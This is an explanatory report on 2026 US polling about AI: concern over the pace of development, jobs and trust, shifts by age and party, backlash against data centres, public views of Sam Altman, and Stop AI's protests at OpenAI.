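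The public's views can be compared only roughly with those of the people who build AI. Most of the public thinks AI is already developing too fast, which goes further than the July letter, in which staff at frontier companies asked for the option to slow down later. But only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so it does not show what most AI researchers think.

### What people are worried about

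People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about jobs or privacy rather than superintelligence. In Gallup's survey, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's survey, 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure. In the September poll, Americans rated protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night, and also mentioned *The Terminator*.

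For this reason, people can favor slowing down without rejecting the arguments that speed serves safety. None of these polls asked whether building AGI early would leave less spare compute for a sudden takeoff, or whether researchers need capable models to study. Theusch could accept both claims and still want AI to slow down, because a gradual takeoff would not save his job. Public agreement with Altman also wouldn't show that he is right about takeoff.

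Public opinion matters to one part of the case, the claim that careful companies should lead. Accepting that claim requires trusting those companies, and most people don't. In Gallup's survey, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. About six in ten of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

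Americans do not trust the government much either, though most want it to regulate AI more. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% of adults said in March that government regulation of AI did not go far enough, up from 69% in April 2025. But two-thirds of the people in Pew's survey had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Some respondents may also mean different things by "regulation".

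### Familiarity, age and party

OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual release would give the public time to understand AI and see its faults. People have since become more familiar with it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew asked the question slightly differently. Over the same period, the share who told Gallup they were knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that use is rising, but that opinions of AI are getting worse.

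This is compatible with OpenAI's argument, because OpenAI said that people would see AI's faults, not that they would like it. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. But finding chatbots useful evidently doesn't make people want AI to develop faster.

Younger adults use AI more than older adults but are also warier of it. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or older. These figures do not show that using AI makes a person more critical, because the young people who avoid chatbots might hold most of the negative views.

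Young adults have quickly become more negative about AI. In 2024, 27% of those aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, and by 2026 the share had risen to 47%. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) connects their rising concern with fear for jobs. In surveys that AI Impacts collected in 2023, young people had been more optimistic than older people.

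Democrats were also more optimistic about AI than Republicans in those early surveys, and that has reversed too. In the September 2026 poll, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in the annual ranking of company reputations it produces with the pollster Harris. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

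The change of president probably explains some of this. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and supported rapid AI development, and Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. But party loyalty can't explain all of it, because Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 41% to 35% in a year. That was the largest drop of any political group Gallup compared, though Republicans still trust businesses on this more than the other groups do.

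### Would people act on it?

Strong opinions about AI in a poll do not show that the issue decides many votes. Respondents to the September poll rated the importance of various goals for AI policy, but were not asked whether AI mattered more to them than prices or health care. A voter whose top issue was AI would also have had trouble choosing a party. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own was better on AI. In Ortutay and Sanders, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that does not mean they would vote for someone else because of it.

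Fortune (2026) reports that AI had a better public image than the Democratic Party in a March survey for NBC News. In that survey, 52% of people viewed the Democratic Party negatively, and 51% viewed the Republican Party negatively.

People have found it easier to act against data centres than against the pace of AI development, because a town can object to a building but has no vote on how quickly OpenAI trains its next model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near them, and that states have begun to scrutinise how much power and water these sites use and what they cost local people. The title comes from Altman, who admitted as much in August while OpenAI was adding several enormous sites across the country. By October, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

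If this opposition succeeds, it could slow AI more than any company's promise has so far, because it would limit the growth of compute. But local opponents may not be trying to slow AI down. A company might satisfy them by bringing its own power plant, paying more tax or moving to a less populated county, none of which would have to delay its training runs. Opposition to a nearby data centre is also limited evidence of what people think about AI, because many would oppose any large industrial building near their home.

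### What people think of Altman

Many Americans have no opinion of Altman. In a survey it funded itself, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 adults from April 21 to 23, 2026, "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" According to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 28% had an unfavourable opinion of him, 18% had a favourable one, 24% were neutral and 31% did not know who he was.

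For its *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker*, YouGov asks people whether they have heard of Altman and, if so, whether they like him. In a 2026 result, 46% had heard of him and 11% liked him. In a Pew survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, about the same share as had heard of Altman in YouGov's result.

A poll of young adults seems much worse for him. CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% did not trust Altman, so at most 31% did. Of the nine executives in the survey, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the least trusted, with 81% distrusting him.

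The large difference from Verasight's 28% probably has more to do with the questions than with age. The CNBC poll asked about trust, and a person might reasonably not trust a stranger with AI. Contrary to the headline, people can also distrust an executive without hating him. Altman did slightly better than Musk and Zuckerberg, so the poll is better evidence of distrust in AI executives generally than of views about him in particular.

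Both surveys took place before September, so they can't show how people responded when Altman called for slower development. They also included no questions about his views on pace, and people may dislike him for other reasons, such as his wealth, the trial or a nearby data centre.

The press has become more hostile to Altman. In May 2023, reporters described a young chief executive who was asking Congress to regulate his own industry. That November, his dismissal made him a symbol in a supposed war between "doomers" and "boomers". Coverage of the 2026 trial was mainly about whether he told the truth. That August, Tangermann (2026) called him "public enemy number one" in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*. Journalists once tried to work out what Altman believed about AI, but by 2026 they were at least as interested in his character and what he planned to build.

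These are a few prominent examples, not a systematic count. Some of the harshest come from Futurism, a website that often mocks AI companies. Its description of Altman is also hard to reconcile with Verasight's survey, in which more people did not recognise his name than disliked him.

### Protests at OpenAI

A small number of people have protested against AI development. Stop AI, a group founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, wants a ban on developing AGI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. A ban goes much further than the slowdown most people favoured in the CBS News poll, so the polls give little reason to think the group speaks for the public.

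In November 2025, Altman received a subpoena while on stage in San Francisco with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. It came from the city's Public Defender's Office and concerned the trial of Stop AI members. The subpoena was part of an ordinary criminal case, though the setting made it look like a protest.

Later that month Stop AI expelled one of its founders after a leader of the group said that the man had punched him in an argument about the organisation. The founder disappeared within days. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack on the offices followed, and the man was still missing in July 2026.
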